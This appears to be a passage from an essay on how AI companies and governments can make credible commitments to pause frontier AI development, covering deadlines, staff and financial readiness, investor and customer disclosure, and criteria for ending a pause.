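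A can set a deadline for B to commit. The deadline should fall before A's losses become hard to reverse, and A should be ready to act when it passes. If A extends the deadline because B sounds encouraging, B has less reason to believe the next one. But a strict deadline can drive away a sincere partner whose board meets a week too late, so A might allow one short extension in return for something specific, such as a date for the board's vote. A should not attach a deadline to safety work that it would do anyway, because B would know that A wouldn't stop.

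### Preparing an organisation to pause

B will also ask whether A could keep up a long pause. If A would run out of money or lose its researchers after two months, its promise to pause for six months is not credible, even if A's managers are sincere.

Staff can undo a pause by leaving or by resisting it. Researchers with nothing to do may take their knowledge to a rival, which would speed up the race that A is trying to slow. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. A could give each capability researcher a second role in advance, with a project and a manager, so that they know what they would do in a pause. Employees who hold much of their wealth in A's shares also lose money if a pause lowers the price, so A could pay more in cash or offer to buy shares back beforehand.

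UA.News reports that more than 100 staff transfers at Anthropic were still under way when the company announced its delay, which suggests that such moves take time. A company that only started planning them in an emergency might spend most of a six-week pause reorganising.

Finances set a harder limit on how long A can pause. Suppose A spends $3 billion a month, earns $2 billion and has $4 billion in reserve. Its money will last four months, as a rival that reads its accounts will know. But pausing research also frees chips that A can use to serve customers. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 66 percent of a company's computing to 20 percent under pacing, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. If the extra capacity earned A another $500 million a month, its reserve would last eight months. A would earn this only if customers wanted more of its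 existing models, and some may leave for a rival with a better one.

Investors should hear about a possible pause before they buy. Anthropic's prospectus warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and cost it revenue, so shareholders can hardly claim the delay surprised them. The rise in its share price on the day it announced the delay is weak evidence that they approved. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its stock indexes. Holland & Knight lists directors' duties to shareholders among the legal risks of pacing, which is a reason for a board to record why it thinks a pause serves the company.

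Customers mostly need to know that what they already use will keep working. In an earlier version of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised to plan its finances for a pause and to keep existing models available to its partners. A should also avoid contracts that promise a new model by a particular date, or else add a clause that lets it delay for safety. Anthropic's present delay hardly tests its customers' patience, because the lost weeks will affect only a later product. A six-month pause would test it much more.

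A also needs to decide in advance what would end the pause and who can end it. 80,000 Hours reports that after OpenAI paused its largest training run in 2026, the people testing its Astra model said they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. B would have more reason to trust A's pause if A had named the tests its model must pass and given someone outside the product team the power to keep the run stopped until the model passed.

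A government has to make similar preparations. It may need a law allowing it to stop a private training run, inspectors who can confirm that the run has stopped, and money for companies whose data centres stand idle. If state A has none of these when B finally agrees to slow down, A will be willing but unable to cooperate.
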